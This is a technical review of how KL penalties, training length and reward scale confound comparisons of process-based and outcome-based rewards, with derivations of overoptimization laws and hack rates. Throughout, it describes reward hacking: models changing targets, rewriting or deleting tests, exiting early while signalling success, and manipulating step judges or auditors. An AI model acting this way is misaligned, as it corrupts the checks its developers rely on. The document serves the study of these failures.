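# Optimization strength, KL penalties and training length as confounds in comparisons of process-based and outcome-based rewards

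## Process rewards, outcome rewards and the settings of a training run

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use this method late in training to make a model better at mathematics, programming or following instructions. An outcome reward scores only the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. A process reward scores individual steps of reasoning or action by how good each one looks.

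Some researchers expect process rewards to produce safer models. To test this, they could train one model with each type of reward and count how often each misbehaves. Suppose the outcome-trained model cheats in 30% of its attempts at a task and the process-trained model cheats in 5%. The difference may be due to the reward type. But if the outcome run lasted 2,000 updates and the process run lasted 200, or if a KL penalty kept the process-trained model close to its starting point, the difference may come mostly from optimization strength, because the process-trained model had less opportunity to find and exploit loopholes.

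### One update

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. It writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule for choosing what to do next a policy. An update is one change to the model's weights.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which illustrates how rewards update a model. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines the direction and size of the change. If one of four responses passes with a reward of 1 and the other three fail with 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation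 is about 0.43. The passing response then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failing response has an advantage of about −0.6. The update makes every token of the passing response somewhat more likely and every token of the failing responses somewhat less likely, and the algorithm limits how much the training objective can gain from changing any one token's probability.

This calculation does not depend on how the response passed the tests. If the response tampered with them, the update strengthens tampering. Training can strengthen a behavior only after the model produces it, so a loophole that the model rarely finds may greatly affect a long run without affecting a short one.

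### The training objective

Over many updates, the algorithm moves the policy toward a maximum of this objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training set *D*, *y* is a response to it from the current policy π, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for that response. E is the average over prompts and responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning. The last term penalizes the policy for diverging from π_ref, and the KL coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty.

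The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference policy is zero when the two are identical, and is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. At 3 nats per response, the trained model gives its own responses, on a geometric average, about twenty times the probability that the reference policy gives them. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, describes the usual way to estimate it, which is to sample responses from the trained model, compute the log-probability of the same tokens under both models, and subtract. Calling the divergence a "distance" is loose, since swapping the two policies gives a different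 number.

Many papers write β for λ, and implementations of the KL penalty differ. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO, commonly subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. One variant in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference policy to the current model at the start of each round, so the penalty measures only the drift since that reset. Some developers set λ to zero, and Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent models whose training recipes have no KL penalty.

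For λ above zero the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left( \frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda} \right)$$

The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with its reward, and *Z*(*x*) rescales the products so that they sum to one. As λ falls, the solution shifts from almost matching the reference policy to putting nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. A real training run only approaches this solution, and how close it gets depends partly on how long it continues.

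### A coding task with a loophole

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small programming task that a model can either solve or cheat on. The model receives several numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It works with two files, solution.py, which holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and test.py, which holds the code that checks the answer. Given 2, 3 and 7 and the target 27, an honest solution is (2 + 7) × 3. But the model can also change the target to 12 and write 2 + 3 + 7, or rewrite the check so that it accepts any expression.

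Training in this environment optimizes a proxy reward, which is given for any output that makes the tests pass, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The designers wanted a valid expression for the original problem, and a separate check that isn't used in training measures this. Khalifa and colleagues call this measure the true reward. A more common name is the gold reward, after *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large "gold-standard" model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Past some point, further gains in the proxy reward can lower the gold reward, which is called overoptimization.

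Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behavior the designers did not want. In the Countdown task, it is defined exactly as a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 0.

An outcome reward here needs only the final test result. A process reward needs a judge, a person or a model, that reads and scores each step. The table shows both rewards for three attempts, with invented step scores.

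| Attempt | Outcome reward | Process rewards, step by step | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries combinations; finds (2 + 7) × 3; enters it | 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 1 |
| Tries combinations; changes the target to 12; enters 2 + 3 + 7 | 1 | 0.8, 0.0, 0.1 | 0 |
| Tries combinations; settles on 2 + 3 × 7; enters it | 0 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 |

Both the outcome reward and the process reward are proxies. The outcome reward is the same for the hack and the honest solution, while the process reward is lower for the hack than even for an honest failure, provided the judge recognizes the edit as a hack.

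Process and outcome rewards differ little in form. An outcome reward, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes it, is zero at every token of a response except the last, while a process reward can be nonzero wherever a step ends. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) therefore treats the outcome reward as a special case of the process reward, with intermediate rewards set to zero.

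The effect of step scores on a model also depends on how the algorithm distributes credit. In *DeepSeekMath*, an outcome reward gives every token of a response the same advantage. With process rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones. An early step therefore gets credit for later steps, and if it changed the target in a way that made them look better, it would receive part of their score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes this link, so each step receives only its own score. Experimenters may describe either method as training on process rewards.

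The source of the scores matters too. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels of whether the steps so far were correct, and another to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Both models score steps, but the second model's labels come from final answers, and Uesato and colleagues class it as outcome-supervised.

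### Measuring a misbehavior rate

A misbehavior rate is the share of a model's responses or episodes (complete attempts at a task) that show a defined unwanted behavior. Even the Countdown task's exact rule misses some tampering. It counts an attempt as an ordinary failure if the model tries to tamper with the check and breaks it, and as honest if the model disables the check but also supplies a valid expression.

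The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A passes the tests in 400 of 1,000 episodes, 100 of them by hacking, and model B passes in 800, 160 of them by hacking. Model B hacks more often as a share of all episodes (16% against 10%) but less often as a share of passing ones (20% against 25%). Uesato and colleagues count reasoning errors only among solutions with a correct final answer, because a simple check catches the solutions with wrong answers. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests agents on text games, measures the hack rate over a series of games that the agent remembers, because hacking often appears only after the agent has built up experience. A longer series gives more chances for at least one hack.

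Ordinary software tasks rarely come with an exact gold reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists common hacks: altering or deleting tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and exiting early while signaling success. An agent may also recover the original fix from its working copy of the project. Researchers have to detect such behavior with rules or another model, and then check the detector. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that its researchers read 400 submissions their rule had labeled as hacks. Reading only labeled submissions can reveal false alarms, but not hacks that the rule missed.

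### Why process rewards might be safer, and how they can fail

Ought (2022), a research organization, argued for process supervision. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so an outcome measure only partly separates good results from results that seem good. As systems become more capable, optimization will find ways to seem good that are easier than being good, such as compromising the sensors behind the measurement. If training does not use the outcome measure, a system gains nothing by corrupting it. Ought also argued that outcome supervision is often impractical for long-range forecasting and policy decisions because the outcomes do not exist yet.

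Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a task in which a model first writes tests and then writes code that must pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing with the later success, which favors tests that are trivially easy to pass. If the reward for the tests instead depends only on how useful they seem to an overseer for the rest of the task, the incentive to set up an easy pass disappears. A strategy that no overseer would approve then gains no reward from a good result. The overseer does not have to recognize the strategy as a hack, because a plan that the overseer cannot follow wins no extra approval. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) adds that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward an unaligned process.

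But training can also teach a model to exploit the judge. Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that training on audits of proposed steps teaches an AI to get high scores from auditors. Byrnes expects the AI's explanations to grow more elaborate and gradually become manipulative, with outright disinformation where auditors cannot check, but considers this much less bad than an AI that manipulates its auditors into helping it escape. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method leaves an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, and they do not expect it to stop hacks that a model can complete in a single step.

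Cruder failures can occur without manipulation. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns of long but empty steps, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns of models that repeat early steps already known to earn partial credit. Adding up the step scores encourages both kinds of padding. In the table above, ten repetitions of the opening step would add 8 points, about three times the honest solution's total of 2.6. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) identifies summation as a primary cause of reward hacking with process reward models, which score solutions step by step. It describes a remedy that values each step by the lowest score that follows it, because padding cannot raise that score.

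### What else can differ between two runs

A confound is a factor that differs between the groups being compared and itself affects the result, so its effect is mixed with the one under study. In a comparison of reward types, an obvious candidate is optimization strength, which is how far training has pushed the model toward higher proxy reward.

The exact solution given earlier shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that on a hard task the reference policy solves the problem in 1% of attempts, tampers with the tests in 1% and fails in 98%, and that solving and tampering both earn a reward of 1. With λ = 1, the optimal policy tampers in 2.6% of attempts. With λ = 0.2, it tampers in 38%, even though the outcome reward is the same. An experimenter who happened to use the larger λ for the process-trained model could therefore find a wide gap in tampering even if the process reward did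 nothing to discourage it.

Two models trained with the same λ can still be under different optimization pressure, because only the ratio *r*/λ enters the solution. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. With the same λ, an outcome reward between 0 and 1 therefore exerts different pressure from a sum of ten step scores, each between 0 and 1. Normalizing the rewards, as GRPO does, changes their scale but does not guarantee equal pressure, because a sum over many steps can still vary more than a single score.

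Before crediting a difference to the reward type, a reader needs to know at least the following about both runs:

- The starting model and any earlier fine-tuning, which determine how readily the model hacks before reinforcement learning begins.
- The number of updates, along with the learning rate, the batch size and the number of responses per prompt.
- The KL coefficient, the reference policy (and whether it stayed fixed), and the KL distance that the run reached.
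- The compute spent, which also depends on model size and response length. A judge that reads every step adds to the bill without training the policy any further.
- The scale of the reward and the rule for combining step scores.
- The share of training tasks with a loophole. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) calls a task hackable if its tests pass on a patch that behaves differently from the correct one, and recommends measuring that share before training.
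- The version of the model that the experimenters evaluated, how they sampled its responses, and what they counted as misbehavior.

A partial list of training settings can mislead, because two runs with the same learning rate may not optimize equally hard. *DeepSeekMath* reports a learning rate of one in a million, a KL coefficient of 0.04, 64 responses per question and a batch size of 1,024. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports the same learning rate, but with a batch size of 64 and 500 updates.

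Khalifa and colleagues controlled for such factors in a related experiment on how the share of cheating examples in a model's earlier fine-tuning data affects later hacking. They fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples, varied the share by replacing honest examples with cheating ones, and held the training budget constant. The effect of reward type is harder to isolate this way because reward type can itself affect some of the quantities an experimenter might hold constant, such as the KL distance a run reaches. Those quantities are then mediators rather than confounders.

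## How true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimized

Overoptimization often begins only after real improvement. The gold reward rises with the proxy reward at first, then levels off and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. How good a trained model looks therefore depends on where along this curve training stopped. Researchers had often noticed this pattern before Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 and fitted equations to it.

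### A reward model in place of people

Fitting such a curve takes many preference labels, which are expensive to collect from people, so Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to score pairs of responses to the same prompt and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

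They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The policies were GPT-3 models already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. They used two optimization methods. The first was PPO, with the KL coefficient set to zero in all but one experiment. The second was best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights.

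In experiments of this kind, the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design, explains that this size difference imitates the real setting, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture. Gao and colleagues also shifted the scores so that the reference policy averages zero, which means a positive gold reward in their results is an improvement over that starting model.

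### The two laws and their peaks

The laws use the square root of the KL distance, *d* = √KL. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change in the policy, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. For best-of-n, the average gold reward is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it, and both values differ between methods. Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trying several on their data rather than deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n law using experiments with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the result of an experiment with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably fails very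 early in training. A version without this flaw extrapolated worse.

To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

The second derivative, −β/*d*, is negative, so this point is a maximum, where the gold reward is β*d*\*. For best-of-n, the same steps give *d*\* = α/(2β).

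For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4 (invented values), then *d*\* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 20 nats. The table shows the gold reward along this curve.

| KL distance (nats) | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The policy gets 85% of the possible gain in the first 5 nats of drift. At 50 nats its gold reward is nearly the same as at 5, but is now falling. A single gold score therefore doesn't distinguish these two policies. By 148 nats the policy has lost the whole gain.

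The peak's position is also very sensitive to the coefficients, because it depends exponentially on their ratio. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 7, and lowering it to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106. A KL distance that is safe for one reward can therefore be far too large for another.

### Why the gold reward turns

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among responses with proxy reward *x̂*, the average gold reward is then

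$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in gold reward. The model improves less than its proxy score suggests, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a different kind of error. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the link between proxy and gold reward is weaker for these responses. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

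True reward doesn't always fall as a proxy is optimized. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-n, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily, depending on how the true reward varies with the proxy reward.

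The effect of optimizing a proxy also depends on how common very large errors in it are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when such errors are rare enough (light-tailed), loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. When large errors are more common (heavy-tailed), some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models the researchers measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

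Process and outcome rewards can err in different ways. A judge of steps may often be slightly wrong, while a test suite may be accurate except for one loophole that gives full marks to a worthless solution. There is therefore no reason to expect true reward to follow the same pattern under both, let alone to peak at the same distance from the initial policy.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can be optimized further before true reward starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, α hardly depended on proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. By the formula above, a lower β means a later and higher peak. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of the course on post-training that the published curves also decline more gently after the peak for larger proxies.

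More training data for the proxy helps too, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size scored little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons gave substantially better results.

A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set is a weaker guide to how well it withstands optimization. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would withstand it equally well, whatever their size and data, and found some weak evidence for this. A newer paper, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), reports results that suggest otherwise. It trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, using a 32B model as the gold standard. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave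 only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Between the peak and the end of the run, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 rating points, compared with 60 for the others. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Still, a process reward model that does well on a benchmark of labeled steps may not withstand optimization well.

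Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect, but they tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. Both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Raychev and colleagues found a clear effect of size when they used a reasoning judge. Their 8B policy peaked around update 130 and their 4B policy around update 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the runs ended at about 460 updates. These results don't strictly contradict each other, since Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL distance and Raychev and colleagues by updates. But policies of different sizes trained for the same number of updates may be at different points on the curve.

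Replacing the proxy during training can also postpone the fall. Developers often collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for *k* such rounds, each covering a distance *d*/*k*, if α and β stay the same and the distances add up:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Under these assumptions, both the distance to the peak and its height grow in proportion to *k*. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment using small models and four rounds of 6,000 PPO updates each. Overoptimization did shrink from round to round, and the best results came from training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far. But for most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, which the formula does not predict.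 Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round under every design they tried.

### From updates and samples to KL distance

Experimenters set the KL distance indirectly, by choosing how many updates to run or how many responses to sample. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so changes in the same direction add up, and *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Doubling the number of updates therefore about quadruples the KL distance. If a run on the example curve reaches *d* = 1 after 100 updates, its gold reward peaks near update 450 and returns to zero near update 1,220.

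Best-of-n moves much more slowly. The standard formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see where it comes from, rank the reference policy's possible responses by proxy reward and let *u* be the percentile of a response, from 0 to 1. A random response has a uniformly distributed *u*. The best of *n* responses has the density *nu*^(*n*−1), since the other *n* − 1 must all fall below it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the KL distance between these two distributions as an integral:

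$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Sampling 10 responses gives 1.4 nats, 100 gives 3.6 and 1,000 gives 5.9. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL distance, although many papers treat it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. As *n* grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time, and the true KL distance approaches log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every response has a different reward and each is so improbable that samples rarely repeat.

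This matters for outcome rewards because many of them only record a pass or a fail. If the reference policy passes in a quarter of its attempts, best-of-n can at most restrict it to its passing responses, choosing among them at random. The KL distance from the reference policy is then at most log 4, or about 1.4 nats, however many responses are sampled. Detailed step scores rarely tie, so best-of-n can keep finding slightly better responses and move further from the reference policy. At *n* = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats for both rewards, which is far too high for the pass/fail one. Comparing a process reward and an outcome reward at the same *n* therefore does not match their KL distances.

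### Why KL distance does not compare across algorithms

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and before overoptimization set in. Lambert puts the difference at a factor of about ten. At 10 nats, a best-of-n policy may be well past its peak gold reward while a PPO policy is still improving.

Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL distance to compare how much different algorithms have optimized, though it gives clean trends within any one of them. They note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. A very small but well-targeted change can also alter behavior substantially while adding little KL.

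The cost of a well-aimed change is easy to work out. Suppose a model tampers with its tests in 1% of episodes, and training raises this to 50% while leaving everything else about its responses the same. The KL distance is

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

Changes in wording alone could easily use up more than that over a long response, so a low KL distance is poor evidence that a model has not learned to hack.

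The warning is about algorithms, but the two reasons for it don't depend on the algorithm and could also apply to two reward types trained with the same algorithm. A process reward that favors a certain style of explanation may change the wording of every step, which would add a lot of KL but have little effect on the final answer. An outcome reward might mostly change one decision, such as whether to edit the tests. At equal KL distance, the outcome-trained model could then have moved much further toward the behavior the experimenter is measuring.

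Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as another measure of optimization. Their two algorithms look more alike when plotted against it, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and then reaches a higher peak gold reward. Proxy reward is harder to use across reward types, because a sum of step scores and a pass rate have no common scale.

### The same curve without a reward model

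Some training methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which rearranges the exact solution for the optimal policy given earlier:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward function. DPO adjusts the policy until the response that people preferred has a higher implied reward than the one they rejected. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with *Z*(*x*) cancels.

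In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump in methods that have no proxy model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of λ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and each model's win rate stood in for the gold reward. The win rate rose with KL distance and then fell. Runs that allowed a large KL distance did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two methods, and the 1B model was much more prone to it than the 6.9B model, which is another sign that policy size can matter.

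The law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in *d* more firmly than the logarithm in the reinforcement learning law.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the preference data constrain the policy. In their simplest example, the data contain two contradictory comparisons, A over B and B over A, and none involving a third response, C. The training loss is at its minimum whenever A and B have equal weight, so it is just as low for a policy that always answers C as for one that splits its probability evenly between A and B.

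The pattern also appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with rubric rewards, which give a response credit for meeting listed criteria. Its gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and had fallen by update 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. With science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within the same 600 updates.

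### How much optimization a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approach the question from the other end and ask how much gold reward *M* comparisons can buy at all. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows like

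$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *K* is the KL distance that the policy may use.

The argument gives two upper bounds on the gain, in a simplified model where gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. First, a policy that stays within *K* nats of a reference policy that does not depend on the rewards can gain at most σ√(2*K*) on average. This matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured. The second bound comes from the amount of data. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different responses and give no information about the rest. Even if the gold rewards of all 2*M* were known, the best option would be to pick the highest, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only like σ√(2 log 2*M*).

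The useful KL budget is therefore about log(*pM*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With *p* = 1, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats, and 300,000 support about 12.6. Increasing the data 500-fold thus less than doubles the budget, and it raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

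To test the dependence on *M*, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. That test shows that the peak grows very slowly with *M*, but it doesn't settle the exact form. Results for the two larger proxies favored √log *M* over log *M* more clearly.

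Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of samples from the reference policy that approximates the exact solution to the penalized objective. Since PPO uses much more KL for the same gain, a budget of 12.6 nats should not be applied to a PPO run. The general point is more useful for comparing reward types. If step labels behave like comparisons, a process reward model built from few labels will support less optimization than one built from many. An outcome reward based on running tests uses no preference data, so the law can't be used to set a budget for it.

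### An average is not a misbehavior rate

All of these laws describe the gold reward averaged over many responses. They do not predict how often a model will tamper with a test or deceive a user, and such misbehavior can become more common while the average gold reward rises. For example, if training on the Countdown task raises honest solutions from 20% to 60% of attempts and hacks from 1% to 20%, the average gold reward triples. The curve then shows a model that is still improving, even though it hacks twenty times as often.

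Averages can also hide what happens on single prompts, since the smooth curve appears only after averaging over many of them. Gao and colleagues give the best-of-n answers to one riddle, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the proxy picks "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picks an answer about a tornado, which has a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picks a pothole, and the gold score recovers to 0.55.

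The experiments by Gao and colleagues also do not compare reward types. Their proxies learned from comparisons of whole responses, so none of them scored individual steps, and none was a programmed check such as a test suite. The results therefore do not show whether a process reward would have a lower β than an outcome reward. The gold model is itself a stand-in for true reward, and the design leaves out any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they actually want.

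Gao and colleagues also thought their laws might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy, which they believed their own models were too weak to do. If a policy finds a way to control its own score, its misbehavior rate could jump from low to high without a gradual decline in gold reward beforehand as a warning. Lambert already sees models exploiting graders, test harnesses and tools in large-scale training on agentic tasks, the settings where comparing process and outcome rewards matters most for safety.

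## What the strength of the KL penalty does to misbehavior rates

The scaling laws describe average gold reward, not how often a model hacks. The penalized objective determines the hack rate at a given KL coefficient λ, at least for a fully optimized policy. That rate can be extremely sensitive to λ.

### The odds of a hack at the optimum

The exact solution given earlier, in which π\* is proportional to π_ref · exp(*r*/λ), takes only a few lines to derive. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = λ log(π\*/π_ref) + λ log *Z*(*x*), where *Z*(*x*) is the number that rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective for each prompt into

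$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximum.

Now compare a hack with an honest response that earns Δ less reward. *Z* cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

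$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{hack})}{\pi^{*}(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hack})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{honest})} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\lambda}\right)$$

If all honest responses earn the same reward and the hack earns Δ more, optimization multiplies the odds of hacking by exactly exp(Δ/λ). If honest rewards vary and the hack earns Δ more than the best honest response, the odds rise by at least this factor.

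Suppose the reference policy hacks in 0.01% of attempts and a hack earns 1 more unit of reward than any honest response. The table shows the optimal policy for several values of λ.

| λ | Factor on the odds | Hack rate | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 786 | 7.3% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 9.2 |

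Halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 takes the model from hacking rarely to hacking in most attempts. The hack rate passes 50% when λ falls below Δ / log((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the hack rate under the reference policy. This threshold is 0.109 in this example and 0.072 for a hack with a *p* of one in a million, so making a hack a hundred times rarer under the reference policy lowers the threshold by only a third.

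The formula also covers rewards that penalize hacking. If a step-level judge scores the hack 0.5 below an honest response, Δ is −0.5, and halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the factor multiplying the odds of hacking from 0.08 to 0.007. The same change in λ can therefore increase hacking under an outcome reward and reduce it under a process reward.

These are rates at the optimum. If a short run never samples a behavior whose initial probability is one in 10,000, the length of the run limits hacking more than λ does.

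### When a hack earns the same as an honest solution

Many hacks earn the same reward as an honest success because both pass the tests. Optimization then makes both more common and failures rarer, but doesn't change the ratio of hacks to honest successes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes reinforcement learning at this optimum as a filter. Its hack fraction is the probability that a rewarded response is a hack, computed for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. At the optimum, this fraction equals the reference policy's for every λ.

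The apparent effect of λ therefore depends on whether tampering is measured as a share of all attempts or only of passing ones. In the earlier example, where the policy starts out solving the task and tampering with its tests equally often, lowering λ from 1 to 0.2 raised tampering from 2.6% to 38% of all attempts, but tampering made up half of the passing attempts at both values of λ.

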